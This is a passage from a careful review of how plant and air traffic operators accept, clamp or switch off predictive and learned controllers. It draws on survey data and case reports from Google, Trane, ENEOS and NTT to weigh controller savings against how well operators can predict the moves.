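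Participants' preferred separation affected how much they changed the planned separation. Westin and colleagues divided participants by whether their usual separation was closer to or further from that of the optimized advice. In Italy's scenario B with the fullest explanation, the median change was zero in the closer group and 2.57 nautical miles in the other. In Sweden's scenario B, the corresponding medians were 1.05 and 3.24 nautical miles.

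The two groups differed significantly in 11 of 84 comparisons (seven measures, three levels of transparency and four cases). Chance alone would produce about four. Ten of the 11 favored the closer group, so the pattern is probably real, but it doesn't fully explain the ratings. The optimized advice in Sweden aimed for nearly the same distance in both scenarios, yet its agreement ratings were high in one and low in the other. Timing, the choice of aircraft and the direction of the turn probably mattered too.

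Transparency had no significant overall effect, and ratings tended to be lower when participants received more information. The explanation showed exactly what separation to expect, so participants could more easily see that they would have chosen something else. A clear display can therefore work as intended and still make an unfamiliar decision less acceptable.

The project's recommendations are more cautious than its conclusion about personalization. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) warn that imitating individuals could make the whole system less efficient, and advise designers to optimize first and then adjust the solution to a person's preferences where feasible. One way to do this would be to let each person set a preferred separation. In a cooling plant, the equivalent might be the margin operators like to keep from a temperature limit,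 which is easier to estimate than their whole strategy.

Cocchioni and colleagues also state that advice based on the group's preferences brings no added benefit. That is hard to reconcile with scenario B in Sweden, where air traffic controllers agreed much more with group advice than with optimized advice. This matters for plants because crews share one learned controller, and a model of the whole group may be the only practical choice. Westin and colleagues point out that an air traffic controller who takes over from another has to understand what the first was doing and why, which is harder if each works with a machine tuned to them individually.

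### Accepting advice and supervising a machine that acts

In all these experiments, the aid displayed its solution before any action was taken, and participants then judged it. None of them tested anticipation, because participants didn't have to predict the solution before seeing it. The faster responses to familiar advice suggest that it takes less effort to check, which is useful for monitoring, but they don't show that participants anticipated it.

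The first MUFASA study gave the aid some autonomy in half the conditions, where it carried out its proposal after 15 seconds unless the participant vetoed it. Westin found no difference between this and asking for consent, but participants usually answered within five or six seconds, so the aid rarely acted automatically. A learned plant controller may make hundreds of moves a day without asking for consent, and its operators have to notice an unusual move without a beep to alert them.

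High acceptance also doesn't mean that the advice is good. Westin and colleagues say that strategic conformance doesn't measure the quality of a decision and will sometimes reproduce human errors. Westin adds that operators can come to trust a system with a familiar style regardless of how well it performs, and sees this as an ethical problem for designers. If operators habitually overcool a building, a learned controller that does the same may get fewer complaints than one that corrects the mistake. The main measures in MUFASA and MAHALO covered acceptance, ratings, response times and changes to the advice, but not fuel or extra distance flown, so they give no estimate of how familiar solutions affect efficiency.

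Westin and colleagues suggest that a new aid could first propose what each person already does, then gradually move toward better solutions as trust grows. This resembles starting LION's adjustable penalty at the setting closest to recorded behavior and then relaxing it. They present the idea as hypothetical and didn't test it. The machine's behavior would also keep changing, so operators would have to relearn it, as they would with frequent retraining.

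## Surveys and case reports of advanced controllers that operators switch off

The air traffic controllers judged each proposal within seconds, but plant operators work with a controller for years and can usually switch it off when they dislike what it does. The longest record of their choices concerns MPC, which reached industry around 1980 and which engineers often group with similar methods as advanced process control. MPC controllers usually aren't learned, but like learned controllers they may adjust many set points at once, sometimes in ways that operators would not.

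### How long advanced controllers stay in service

The usual measure is the service factor, the share of time that a controller is switched on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) gives average service factors of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a Solomon study of ethylene plants. Both figures come secondhand from a 2002 trade article, without saying how many controllers were included or how the service factor was measured.

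David Shook's 2006 article also gives a much bleaker estimate: 25% of MPC applications fail within months, 40% fail within about three years, 25% keep delivering reduced benefits and only 10% improve. Shook cites no source for these shares, and he was chief technical officer of Matrikon, which sold software for monitoring controllers. The shares are also hard to reconcile with the two averages. If 65% of controllers were permanently off after three years, the average service factor of all controllers older than that could not exceed 35%. Perhaps the surveys left out abandoned controllers, or plants put many of them back into service, or "fail" includes controllers that still run but earn little.

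Other estimates measure how long advanced process control projects or their benefits last, but not how often operators turn off working controllers. Honeywell's *How to cut your advanced process control costs* (2019), a notice promoting advice on how to keep the benefits, cites a survey of users in which benefits fell by 30% to 50% within three years. A thesis, *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, gives the reported life of these projects as 18 to 48 months, compared with 20 to 30 years for the process units they serve.

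Operators also switch off simple controllers that they know well, so familiarity alone doesn't keep a controller in service. Kano and Ogawa, in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, cite an average of 70% of PID controllers in automatic mode, compared with 90% at one Japanese plant. These are shares of loops rather than of time, so they don't show whether MPC does better or worse.

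Not every controller should run all the time. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, spent more than a week observing operations at more than five refineries. They found that operators typically turned advanced control off in abnormal situations, because it was unsuited to those situations and could only be fully on or fully off. A controller in a plant with frequent upsets will therefore have a low service factor, however predictable it is.

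Switching the controller off at such a moment leaves the operator in a difficult position. Krebsbach and Musliner point out that the controller has been holding the plant close to several limits to maximize profit, so conditions can deteriorate quickly once something goes wrong. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says operators soon lose their feel for how far to move each variable by hand.

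### Limits that operators narrow

A controller can have a high service factor and still do almost nothing. Operators can usually set the upper and lower limits within which MPC may move each variable. If they set these limits close together, which engineers call clamping or pinching, the controller stays on but can move the variables very little.

In *Switching off*, Boder describes an optimizer that coordinated the controllers for several distillation columns and a refinery's catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The operators had kept the optimizer switched off for quite a while. Boder, a consultant with 39 years' experience, found that they had gradually clamped most of the limits until the optimizer had almost nothing left to adjust. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers.

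Clamping set points quickly reduces a controller's options because the effects multiply. If operators narrow each clamped set point to a fifth of its range, the controller keeps 20% of its combinations of settings with one clamped, 4% with two, and about 0.03% with five.

Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou write in *MPC* that operators typically narrow ("pinch") a controller's limits when it performs badly or when they don't understand it, to keep the plant in a region where they feel comfortable. These two very different causes produce the same record in the plant historian. Narrowing the limits is also a sensible way to make a controller more predictable, since a temperature confined between 101 and 103 °C can't move far from what anyone expects, but the plant loses whatever it would have gained outside that range.

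A few sites lock some limits so that operators can't clamp them. Boder notes that operators who dislike the controller then have to switch it off, which forces engineers to deal with the problem. Such a site could report a lower service factor than one that allows clamping, yet get more benefit from its controller. Dhaliwal, in *Making APC Work*, advises managers to measure actual performance, not just uptime.

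### Stated reasons for switching off

Emerson, which sells control systems, warns that operators will turn off a controller if they don't understand what it is doing. Shook writes that operators quickly adjust or shut off a controller that pushes toward limits they find illogical. Both claims are plausible, but neither source gives a count of cases, and both claims appear beside advice to buy or do more of something the company offers.

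Boder also sells advanced control services, but his list of reasons is more useful because it distinguishes several causes. The assessments of each cause in the right-hand column below are not from his article.

| Reason for switching off | Would more recognizable moves help? |
|---|---|
| The model is wrong or no longer fits the plant | No, engineers need to correct the model |
| A limit that operators care about is missing | Partly, because adding it would bring the moves closer to theirs |
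| The tuning or the economic objective is wrong | Not by itself |
| An operator missed the training | Possibly, since familiar moves need less explanation |
| The controller relieves a constraint in a way operators dislike | Yes, though the controller may be right |
| Operators prefer to run the unit by hand | Probably not |

In practice, these causes are hard to tell apart. Suppose a heat exchanger fouls and the controller's model overestimates how well the exchanger cools. The controller keeps making moves that are too small, and the operator reports not understanding what it is doing. An engineer might record the cause as a lack of training when the fault is in the model.

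The closest thing to a count is a 2009 survey of Japanese companies, reported by Kano and Ogawa, in which control engineers answered questions about 305 MPC applications. Passing on engineering skills accounted for 44% of the answers about maintenance problems, responding to deteriorating performance for 33%, and educating operators for only 7%. The most common general problem was sensitivity to model error, at 26%.

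This is weak evidence that unfamiliar behavior is a minor problem compared with poor models and a shortage of engineers, because the people who answered were not the ones who switch controllers off, and the published categories did not include surprising moves. *Support Practices for Advanced Process Control Part 1* (2010) describes a survey of ethylene producers that also went to engineers rather than operators. The senior process control engineer at each plant received it and also judged how effective the controllers seemed. That engineer may not know why the night shift turned the controller off, even if they should know when a model is out of date.

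Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) looked more directly at operators' work in *The MPC elucidator*. They used a cognitive task analysis, which maps what people need to know and decide, to design a decision aid that gives operators better information without changing the controller's moves.

The Japanese survey also covered self-tuning PID control, which adjusts its own gains, and 17 of 19 answers reported no use of it. Kano and Ogawa write that engineers and operators vaguely distrusted it as a black box, but also that it was hard to obtain in a practical form and worked no better than simpler methods.

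### Correct moves that look wrong

Some MPC moves surprise operators even when the model and tuning are good. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, gives an example from a paper machine, where steam pressure in two dryer sections controls the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target. If each point has its own control loop, one loop brings its moisture back, while the other reaches its maximum steam pressure and leaves its moisture too high. MPC instead dries the paper below target at the first point, because the extra drying brings the moisture at the second point closer to its target.

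Invented numbers show why. Suppose the second moisture is stuck 1 point too high, and drying the paper by an extra $d$ points at the first position lowers the second moisture by $0.5d$. If MPC gives both errors equal weight, it minimizes

$$d^2 + (1 - 0.5d)^2$$

which is lowest at $d = 0.4$. The first moisture ends up 0.4 points too low and the second 0.8 points too high. The sum of squared errors falls from 1.0 to 0.8, but an operator used to separate loops sees a moisture that was on target leave it for no apparent reason. Forbes and colleagues say that an operator may turn MPC off whenever its actions are hard to understand, and perhaps leave it off for the rest of the shift.

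Larger surprises can occur when MPC uses linear programming to choose its economic targets. This method normally picks a corner of the permitted region, where several limits meet. Kano and Ogawa explain that when two corners are almost equally profitable, a slight change can make the optimum jump from one to the other, which suddenly changes the set points. Similar near-ties make retrained policies differ, but here the controller has not changed. Operators may also encounter some combinations of limits long after the engineers have left, because commissioning lasts two to three weeks, according to Darby and colleagues, and some conditions occur only in certain seasons.

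Operators don't always reject a controller that makes an unfamiliar move. At a Mitsubishi Chemical plant in Japan, operators had kept the pressure in an ethylene column constant for more than 20 years. MPC lowered the pressure, which improved the separation and allowed the plant to produce more. A skilled operator said he was "speechless with surprise" at how much the plant had been losing all that time. This is a single testimonial, and the paper's second author had worked for the company for many years, but it shows that an operator can welcome a surprising move when the benefit is visible.

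Operators can also keep using a controller that makes mistakes if they can predict them. Krebsbach and Musliner describe a cracker that loses half its combustion air. The temperature falls, and a simple control loop would respond by adding hot catalyst, which makes matters worse. Under the plant's procedure, operators give the loop an abnormally low set point so that it doesn't react. This works because they know the loop's rule. Such a workaround would be much harder to find for a controller that moves dozens of variables together, and turning the controller off may be the only safe choice.

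### Changing the controller to win acceptance

One common recommendation is to use several small controllers instead of a large one. Forbes and colleagues note that when operators remove a variable, the controller recalculates its other moves, which are easier to anticipate if there are few of them. Darby and colleagues suggest starting with separate controllers where engineering staff are scarce, and merging them once people gain experience and confidence.

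Small controllers may stay in service longer than large ones even if operators can't predict them any better. Boder observes that operators tend to switch off an entire controller when one part has a problem. Suppose a plant has four sections, and each independently has a problem 5% of the time. Four separate controllers would each be in service 95% of the time, but a single controller that operators switch off whenever any section has a problem would be in service only 81% of the time. If a plant split its controller and saw this improvement, that would not show that the smaller controllers were more predictable. The plant would also have to subtract from the gain any benefit it lost by no longer coordinating the four sections.

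Engineers can also increase move suppression. Forbes and colleagues plot the response of a simple MPC controller with five weights on movement, from 0.1 to 1,000, and each tenfold increase changes the character of the response. They use the plot to show that tuning takes a lot of trial and error, and don't report which response operators prefer. Darby and colleagues mention a commercial method that first makes the smallest moves that will bring the plant within its limits, and only then optimizes profit. This should help avoid large moves for very small gains.

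Boder's advice comes closest to making a controller recognizable to operators. Boder recommends that engineers ask several shift operators how they run the unit by hand before designing the controller, including which variables they move and how they relieve each constraint. The controller's priorities can then match the operators' where the economics allow. None of these recommendations comes with service factors from before and after the change.

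Kano and Ogawa report results before and after retuning, but for PID loops. At a large monomer plant with 190 loops, operators had made the control very loose, so disturbances easily upset the process and the operators had to keep adjusting set points and valves by hand. Engineers retuned 112 loops in 12 days. The standard deviation of the controlled variables fell by 37% on average, and the standard deviation of the controllers' outputs fell by 28%.

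The 29 level controllers at this plant show how an attempt at gentle control can backfire. Operators had lowered the gain to keep the outputs from moving, but the reset time, which sets how slowly the integral term acts, was too short. For a tank level under PI control, the damping ratio is

$$\zeta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{k K_p T_i}$$

where $k$ is how fast the level responds, $K_p$ is the gain and $T_i$ is the reset time. The level doesn't oscillate if $\zeta$ is at least 1. If an operator starts from $\zeta = 1$ and cuts the gain to a sixteenth, $\zeta$ falls to 0.25, and each swing is 44% as large as the one before. Making the reset time sixteen times longer would stop the oscillation and keep the low gain. The retuned loops let the levels vary more, which steadied the flows. Kano and Ogawa don't say whether operators left more of the loops in automatic mode afterward.

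### When a smaller saving is worth more

A controller saves nothing while it is off, so one that gives up some performance to behave in ways operators recognize could save more over a year than a better-performing one they switch off. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Controller | Saving while in service | Time in service | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 60% | 6.0% |
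| Recognizable | 8% | 90% | 7.2% |

The unfamiliar controller would have to be in service 72% of the time to match the recognizable one. The theoretical trade-off curve does not account for time out of service.

The result depends heavily on the 60% figure. If the unfamiliar controller ran 77% of the time, the average for ethylene plants, it would save 7.7%, and the recognizable one would need to run 96% of the time to match it. If the unfamiliar controller ran 86% of the time, as in the Shell survey, the recognizable one would save less even if it ran all the time. Accepting a lower saving to gain running time therefore makes sense only where operators often switch off the controller that saves more.

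The saving also depends on when operators switch the controller off. The table is based on the same saving in every hour. Suppose instead that the unfamiliar controller could save 15% during the most difficult 40% of hours and 6.7% during the rest, which still averages 10%. If operators switch it off in those difficult hours, it saves only 4% overall. Clamping could similarly reduce the recognizable controller's saving. If narrower limits halve its saving for half of its time in service, its overall saving falls from 7.2% to 5.4%, while its service factor stays at 90%.

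The largest uncertainty is how much of the difference in service time comes from recognizable behavior. The unfamiliar controller is off 40% of the time. If poor models, maintenance and plant upsets account for 25 of those 40 points, they would probably affect the recognizable controller too. It could then run at most 75% of the time, and at 75% it would save 6.0%, the same as the unfamiliar one. None of the surveys or case reports breaks down time out of service by cause in this way.

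## Records of learned controllers running cooling systems and chemical plants

MPC has been documented through decades of surveys and service factors, but the record for learned controllers consists of a few named installations, and most accounts of them come from the companies that built or sell them. These accounts cover savings more than operators' experience with the controller. They also describe the measures engineers took before letting a learned controller run a real plant, some of which affect how well people could predict its actions.

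### Google's data centers

From 2016, a machine-learning system recommended cooling settings to operators at Google's data centers, who checked and applied them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. They also found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. Google then built a version that controls the cooling directly.

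This controller reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. It chooses its settings in much the same way as a related controller that Luo and colleagues later tested in commercial buildings. It drops any action whose predicted effect is too uncertain. The chosen actions then go through two checks, one against limits that the data-center operators defined and one by the local control system against its own limits. Operators can turn off AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules.

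Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms of this kind and present them all as safety and reliability measures. One of them, a smooth transfer back to the ordinary rules, probably also helped operators, since they don't face a sudden jump in the settings when they take over. Google also held the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which at least ruled out the most extreme surprises. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Companies seldom admit publicly that restricting a deployed controller reduces its energy savings, but Google did not say by how much.

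When direct control began, the data centers used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had historically. Nine months later the saving was about 30%, and Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to the growing amount of training data. The company reported these figures itself and compared the sites with their own past, so any other improvement to the cooling during those months would also have raised the savings. Google (2016) had earlier claimed a cut of up to 40% from machine learning. The difference between 40% and 30% doesn't show how much the narrower range reduced the savings, because the first figure is a maximum and the second is an average.

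The controller surprised people. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, called it "amazing" that it had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Like the Japanese operator who watched MPC lower the pressure in his ethylene column, he welcomed the surprise. His remark comes from the company's own announcement, and we can't tell from it whether he could have predicted the controller's behavior the following winter. He could probably have predicted the direction, since it is easy to remember that colder weather leads to colder water.

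The controller's present status is unclear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's system in the present tense but cites savings from 2016. Google Cloud's *Agile AI architectures* (2025) describes a shift to liquid cooling for AI hardware, which would presumably require retraining a controller trained on the older equipment. Researchers also disagree about what kind of controller it was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning because it may have been a form of predictive control, while Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, say their own reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to it. The distinction matters little to an operator, because in both cases neural networks fitted to plant data determined the control actions.

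### Two chiller plants on alternate days

Luo and colleagues tested their controller with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. One site was a university plant that cooled several buildings, and the other was a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The account is unusually detailed about what the controller could do. At one of the sites, its 12 choices were:

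- the water temperature of each of three chillers, from 40 to 52 °F (4 to 11 °C)
- the temperature of the cooling-tower water, the flow of condenser water and the pressure that drives the chilled water
- how many chillers, towers, condenser pumps and chilled-water pumps to run
- two settings for free cooling, in which cold weather does the work and the chillers' compressors stay off

Even a coarse grid of these settings has about ten million combinations, and the controller had only a minute to choose one. It therefore generated candidates by changing its previous settings, drawing the sizes of the changes evenly on a logarithmic scale between the smallest and largest steps allowed. If those steps were 0.1 and 5 °F, half of the candidate values for a temperature would lie within about 0.7 °F of the current one. This pruning kept the search fast and allowed fine adjustments. It may also have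 kept many moves small, and the largest allowed step limited how far a set point could move in five minutes. But the reward ignored the previous move, so the controller would take the largest step whenever that step had the best score.

The team wrote rules, based on expert knowledge and past data, to decide how many chillers ran, and left the other choices to the learned part. They did this to make learning easier, because the chillers were not to switch on and off more than once every two hours and the neural networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The number of running chillers is probably the choice that operators notice most. As a side effect of the team's decision, anyone who knew the rules could have foreseen when these machines, the largest in the system, would start and stop.

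This controller minimized average power over a fixed horizon rather than discounting later rewards, partly for technical reasons and partly because facility managers find that objective easier to understand. A manager can grasp "use as little power as possible over the next 15 minutes" more readily than a discount factor of 0.99. But knowing the goal doesn't tell the manager which of 100,000 candidate combinations the controller will choose next.

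The choice of training data moved the design away from familiar behavior. The plant's ordinary program, its sequence of operations, had produced about ten times as much data as the learned controller. But many of the program's settings never changed, so networks trained on its record tended to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the other readings alone. As part of the remedy, Luo and colleagues trained only on data from periods when the learned controller was in charge. They also penalized uncertain predictions, which they describe as a way to keep a policy close to the behavior that generated its data. That data came from the controller's own behavior, including its experiments, so the penalty did not keep it close to the program that people at the site knew.

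The team checked new models against a few dozen relationships that experts expected to hold. For instance, running two chillers instead of one should take more power at a light load and less at a heavy one. The team came to base deployment decisions mainly on the average error on these checks, and accepted somewhat larger ordinary prediction errors in exchange. A passing model's predictions match what the experts expect each move to do to the plant, which should prevent some moves that would look senseless to them. But two models that pass the same checks can still rank combinations differently. The networks were retrained every day, so policy churn could have changed the controller's rankings overnight, although averaging the predictions of ten networks should have dampened this.

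About 5% of the moves, or roughly 14 a day, were exploratory. The controller chose them at random, so even someone who knew its policy perfectly could not have predicted them.

### Savings, limits and handovers in the Trane trials

Each trial lasted three months, and the learned controller and the ordinary program ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. The ordinary program was a fairly strong baseline, because the team had tuned it while preparing the sites. The learned controller did best in cool weather and at light loads, when the equipment had capacity to spare. Its advantage also grew during the trial, which may have been due to more data, software fixes or the weather.

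Some of these savings came from actions that people at the site would not have expected. In a sample of similar conditions, the ordinary program kept the condenser-water set point fixed, while the learned controller varied it and on average chose colder water. The cooling towers then used more power, but the chillers' power use fell by a larger amount.

The controller also learned to compensate for a faulty sensor reading. The water leaving the plant was supposed to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), as measured by a master sensor. One chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the master sensor, so a set point of 45 °F produced water at 43 °F. The controller learned to enter 47 °F, which produced water at the 45 °F limit. This was correct and efficient, but an operator who saw a set point two degrees above the limit could reasonably have taken it for an error.

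The controller had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting conditions. Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to write the rules down, and the first attempts conflicted. Several times, the team found that these safety limits forbade something the ordinary program was doing and the learned controller would also have done, so they relaxed the limits.

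The plant accepted the controller's settings only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the ordinary program automatically if the controller broke a limit by too much or found no permitted combination of settings. The research team and Trane could also disable it whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable. Luo and colleagues don't say how often they did so or why, though a log of those occasions would be the closest thing to a record of unwelcome surprises.

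They also left the two hours after each change of controller out of the analysis, so that one controller's effects would not count toward the other's results. With daily changes, a three-month trial has about 90 handovers, half of them from the learned controller to the familiar program. Data from the omitted hours could show whether the learned controller tended to leave the plant in an awkward state, although these handovers were to a program, not a person. The daily changes also can't have helped operators learn how either controller behaved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts the trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting deployment.

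### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The longest record comes from one distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. PID loops and advanced process control had both failed to automate these adjustments.

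The learned controller that took over the task uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, a reinforcement learning algorithm that the control-system maker Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (Yokogawa, 2022). Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the algorithm learned to set the valves there. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute says the algorithm needs only a limited number of trials, even with many sensors and valves. He adds that the key is to build knowledge of process control into the reward (Yokogawa, 2023). Neither announcement specifies the reward, so it isn't clear whether it penalizes abrupt valve moves.

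Before letting the controller operate the valves, the engineers checked its behavior against past and live data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that the team went back to training if the controller's behavior was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. According to the article, operators then spent six months reviewing each recommendation and manually entering the ones they accepted.

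If the operators kept to their usual 15-minute interval, they saw about 17,500 recommendations during those six months, compared with the 13 to 29 examples seen by the volunteers who learned to predict a robot arm. The six months would also have been a good time to test whether operators could anticipate the controller, by having each one write down a setting before seeing the controller's, but none of the accounts mentions such a test.

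In the first long run, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, the controller ran the column for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with members of the production team, one member describes getting several phone calls during the run from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it could do things with the valves that they had not thought of. The team also says that the controller sometimes makes valve moves that "humans would never think of", and that people can learn from watching them.

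A service factor of 100% for those five weeks would not have shown the operators' unease. They were still surprised after six months of entering the controller's moves by hand. Perhaps the strangest recommendations had never reached the valves, because operators entered only those they accepted, or perhaps some of the callers had taken little part in the review. Retraining the controller when its behavior was hard to explain evidently did not make it do only what people expected.

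The team says operators now feel comfortable with the controller. The operators may have learned to anticipate it, or they may only have noticed that the level stays within 5% of its target whatever the valves do. One team member puts the controller's reliability at 100%, and such confidence can lead people to stop checking.

### Four years of use and a 40% saving

The test continued for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa claims that it cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of all the steam the column uses, the total saving would be 10%. Later accounts repeat the 40% figure without the footnote.

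The comparison with manual control also does not measure what the company gave up to make the controller acceptable. Engineers rejected versions whose behavior was hard to explain, and some of these may have used less steam. The engineers have not published the savings of the rejected versions.

It is also uncertain how often the controller's behavior has changed. According to the interview, a new and more stable version went into service in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a shutdown. Both statements could be true if they refer to different shutdowns or if the revision was an optional improvement. If the company replaced the version from the 35-day run, operators who had just got used to it had to start learning again two months later. At the time of the interview, the team was working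 on a further version and planned to return to the current one if the new one didn't work.

By 2026, the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without any problems attributable to the model, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials. Shook estimates that about two-thirds of MPC applications fail within three years, so four years is a good record. But the record covers only two valves on one column, and the vendor chose to publicize it. The team had also deliberately picked a task that operators disliked and that no existing controller did well, so operators had less reason to switch the controller off than if it had replaced a program they trusted.

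### Larger plants and a brewer's schedule

Yokogawa (2025) reports a more ambitious use of the same algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated controllers run the unit that removes acid gases. The company introduced them in three phases, optimizing one section after another until they controlled the core process. It reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% in power, but a detailed evaluation is still under way. It also says operators intervene by hand much less often. This may be because they trust the controllers, because the controllers run the process better, or because operators hesitate to interfere with several controllers that depend on each other.

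ENEOS Corporation, which belongs to the same group as the owner of the Yokkaichi column, has carried out two other projects in Japan with the software company Preferred Networks, both at its Kawasaki Refinery. In the first, a system ran a butadiene extraction unit for two days by adjusting 12 valves. *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (Preferred Networks, 2021) explains that the system uses past data, supplemented by simulation, to predict future sensor values and the valve operations required. The version in continuous operation since January 2023 adjusts nine valves, according to *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (Preferred Networks, 2023).

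In January 2024, the partners extended the approach to the unit that distills crude oil. ENEOS (2024) says the system there monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at once, including when the refinery switches from one crude to another. AI now runs both units in regular operation, according to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

The companies say that these systems are more economical, stable and efficient than manual operation, but they don't give percentages. Learning from past valve operations might have made the systems' moves resemble the operators', but the companies don't compare the two in their announcements. They said they aimed to depend less on the varying skills of individuals. Even if each valve's move looked familiar, operators could find it hard to predict how all 13 would move together. One member of the Yokkaichi team said that a person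 can't operate even two valves at once.

The operator could predict the control moves much better in a small trial at a brewery in Kyoto Prefecture. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* describes how Yokogawa's algorithm learned on a simulation of the fermentation and produced a schedule of tank temperatures before the batch began. The brewmaster reviewed the schedule and set the temperatures by hand, and so knew every change in advance. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336, and the beer met all the quality criteria in the tasting.

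A fixed schedule suits a process that behaves much the same way each time. It can't respond to a disturbance, so the person following it has to. A cooling plant's schedule for the next day would depend on the weather forecast, and the plant would lose savings whenever the forecast was wrong. The brewery trial was a single proof of concept and did not compare the schedule with a controller that adjusts the temperature as fermentation progresses.

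### A product that copies skilled operators

Engineers can also prioritize familiarity by training a model to imitate operators. NTT Communications, working with Yokogawa Solution Service, had tried to model the inside of a chemical reactor from operating data but found it too complex, so it modeled the operators instead. The company's *AI Solution to Assist the Operations of Complex Chemical Plants* describes a model that learned from records of past operation under different conditions. In the company's tests, the model's outputs matched the operators' actions very closely. NTT began selling it in April 2022 to advise operators at plants that still need manual control. The operator sees the recommended value and the reasons for it, then decides what to do.

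According to an NTT Communications brochure (2022), the system also displays the difference between the recommended set point and the actual one. The brochure presents this display only as a feature for customers, but it would also be useful for research, because a plant that stored the differences would have a continuous measure of how recognizable the model is to each crew.

NTT acknowledges that its model can hardly achieve better control than people do by hand, because it copies human work. This places the product at the left-hand end of the theoretical trade-off curve. It may still be worth buying if experienced operators are retiring, since the alternative is then a novice.

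A clone can also do worse than the people it imitates, especially in states missing from the record. To counter this, *Industrial Plant Automation with Behavioral Cloning and Its Calibration* (Katashima, Mizuno and colleagues at NTT, 2025) adds a correction proportional to the control error. If the clone outputs a valve position of 40%, the error is 2 °C and the gain is 1.5 percentage points per degree, the valve goes to 43%. An operator who knows what the clone would have done could calculate the correction, so it needn't make the controller harder to predict. The method has been tested only on a simulated stirred-tank reactor.

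### Measures for people and measures for safety

The table sorts the measures in these accounts by purpose. The middle column lists measures that engineers took for other reasons but that may have made the controllers' moves easier to predict.

| System | Meant to help people understand or accept it | Possible side benefit for foresight | Aimed at safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centers | None described | Narrow operating range, smooth transfer to ordinary rules | Removal of uncertain actions, two checks against limits, monitoring, operator override |
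| Trane trials | Fixed planning horizon | Largest allowed step, written rules for the number of chillers | Limits on settings and conditions, automatic return to the ordinary program, operator switch |
| Yokkaichi column | Approval by veteran operators, retraining when behavior was hard to explain, six months of manual entry | Rule-based limits | Alarms, interlocks, operator stop |
| Fadhili gas plant | None described | Introduction in three phases | Evaluation before use, existing safety functions |
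| Kawasaki Refinery | None described | Learning from past valve operations | None described |
| NTT advice system | Imitation of skilled operators, display of reasons | – | The operator makes every decision |

The safety measures are more numerous and more specific. They prohibit certain actions and return control to a familiar system when the controller breaks a rule. An operator can rely on them without knowing what the controller will do within the limits, but a takeover can also begin while the controller is within those limits, after a pump failure or a change in the weather.

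Only two of the measures meant to help people changed the controller's actions. NTT trained its model to copy operators, and the Yokkaichi team retrained its controller when it could not explain the controller's behavior. The fixed horizon in the Trane trials made the objective easier to describe, and the months of manual entry changed what the operators knew rather than the policy. In these accounts, nobody tried to outperform the operators while keeping the controller close to a model of their behavior, as the offline experiments did in simulation.

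None of the accounts reports asking operators to predict a controller's moves, and none compares the same controller with and without one of these measures. Luo and colleagues explain that their trials were too short for such comparisons. Weather, load and equipment all change over time, so each version would have had to run alongside the other long enough to meet a similar range of conditions. The published savings are therefore for controllers with all their measures in place. A controller held to small steps, written chiller rules and 83 limits still beat a tuned program by 9% to 13%, but the trials don't show how much more it would have saved without those restrictions, or how many of its moves operators anticipated.
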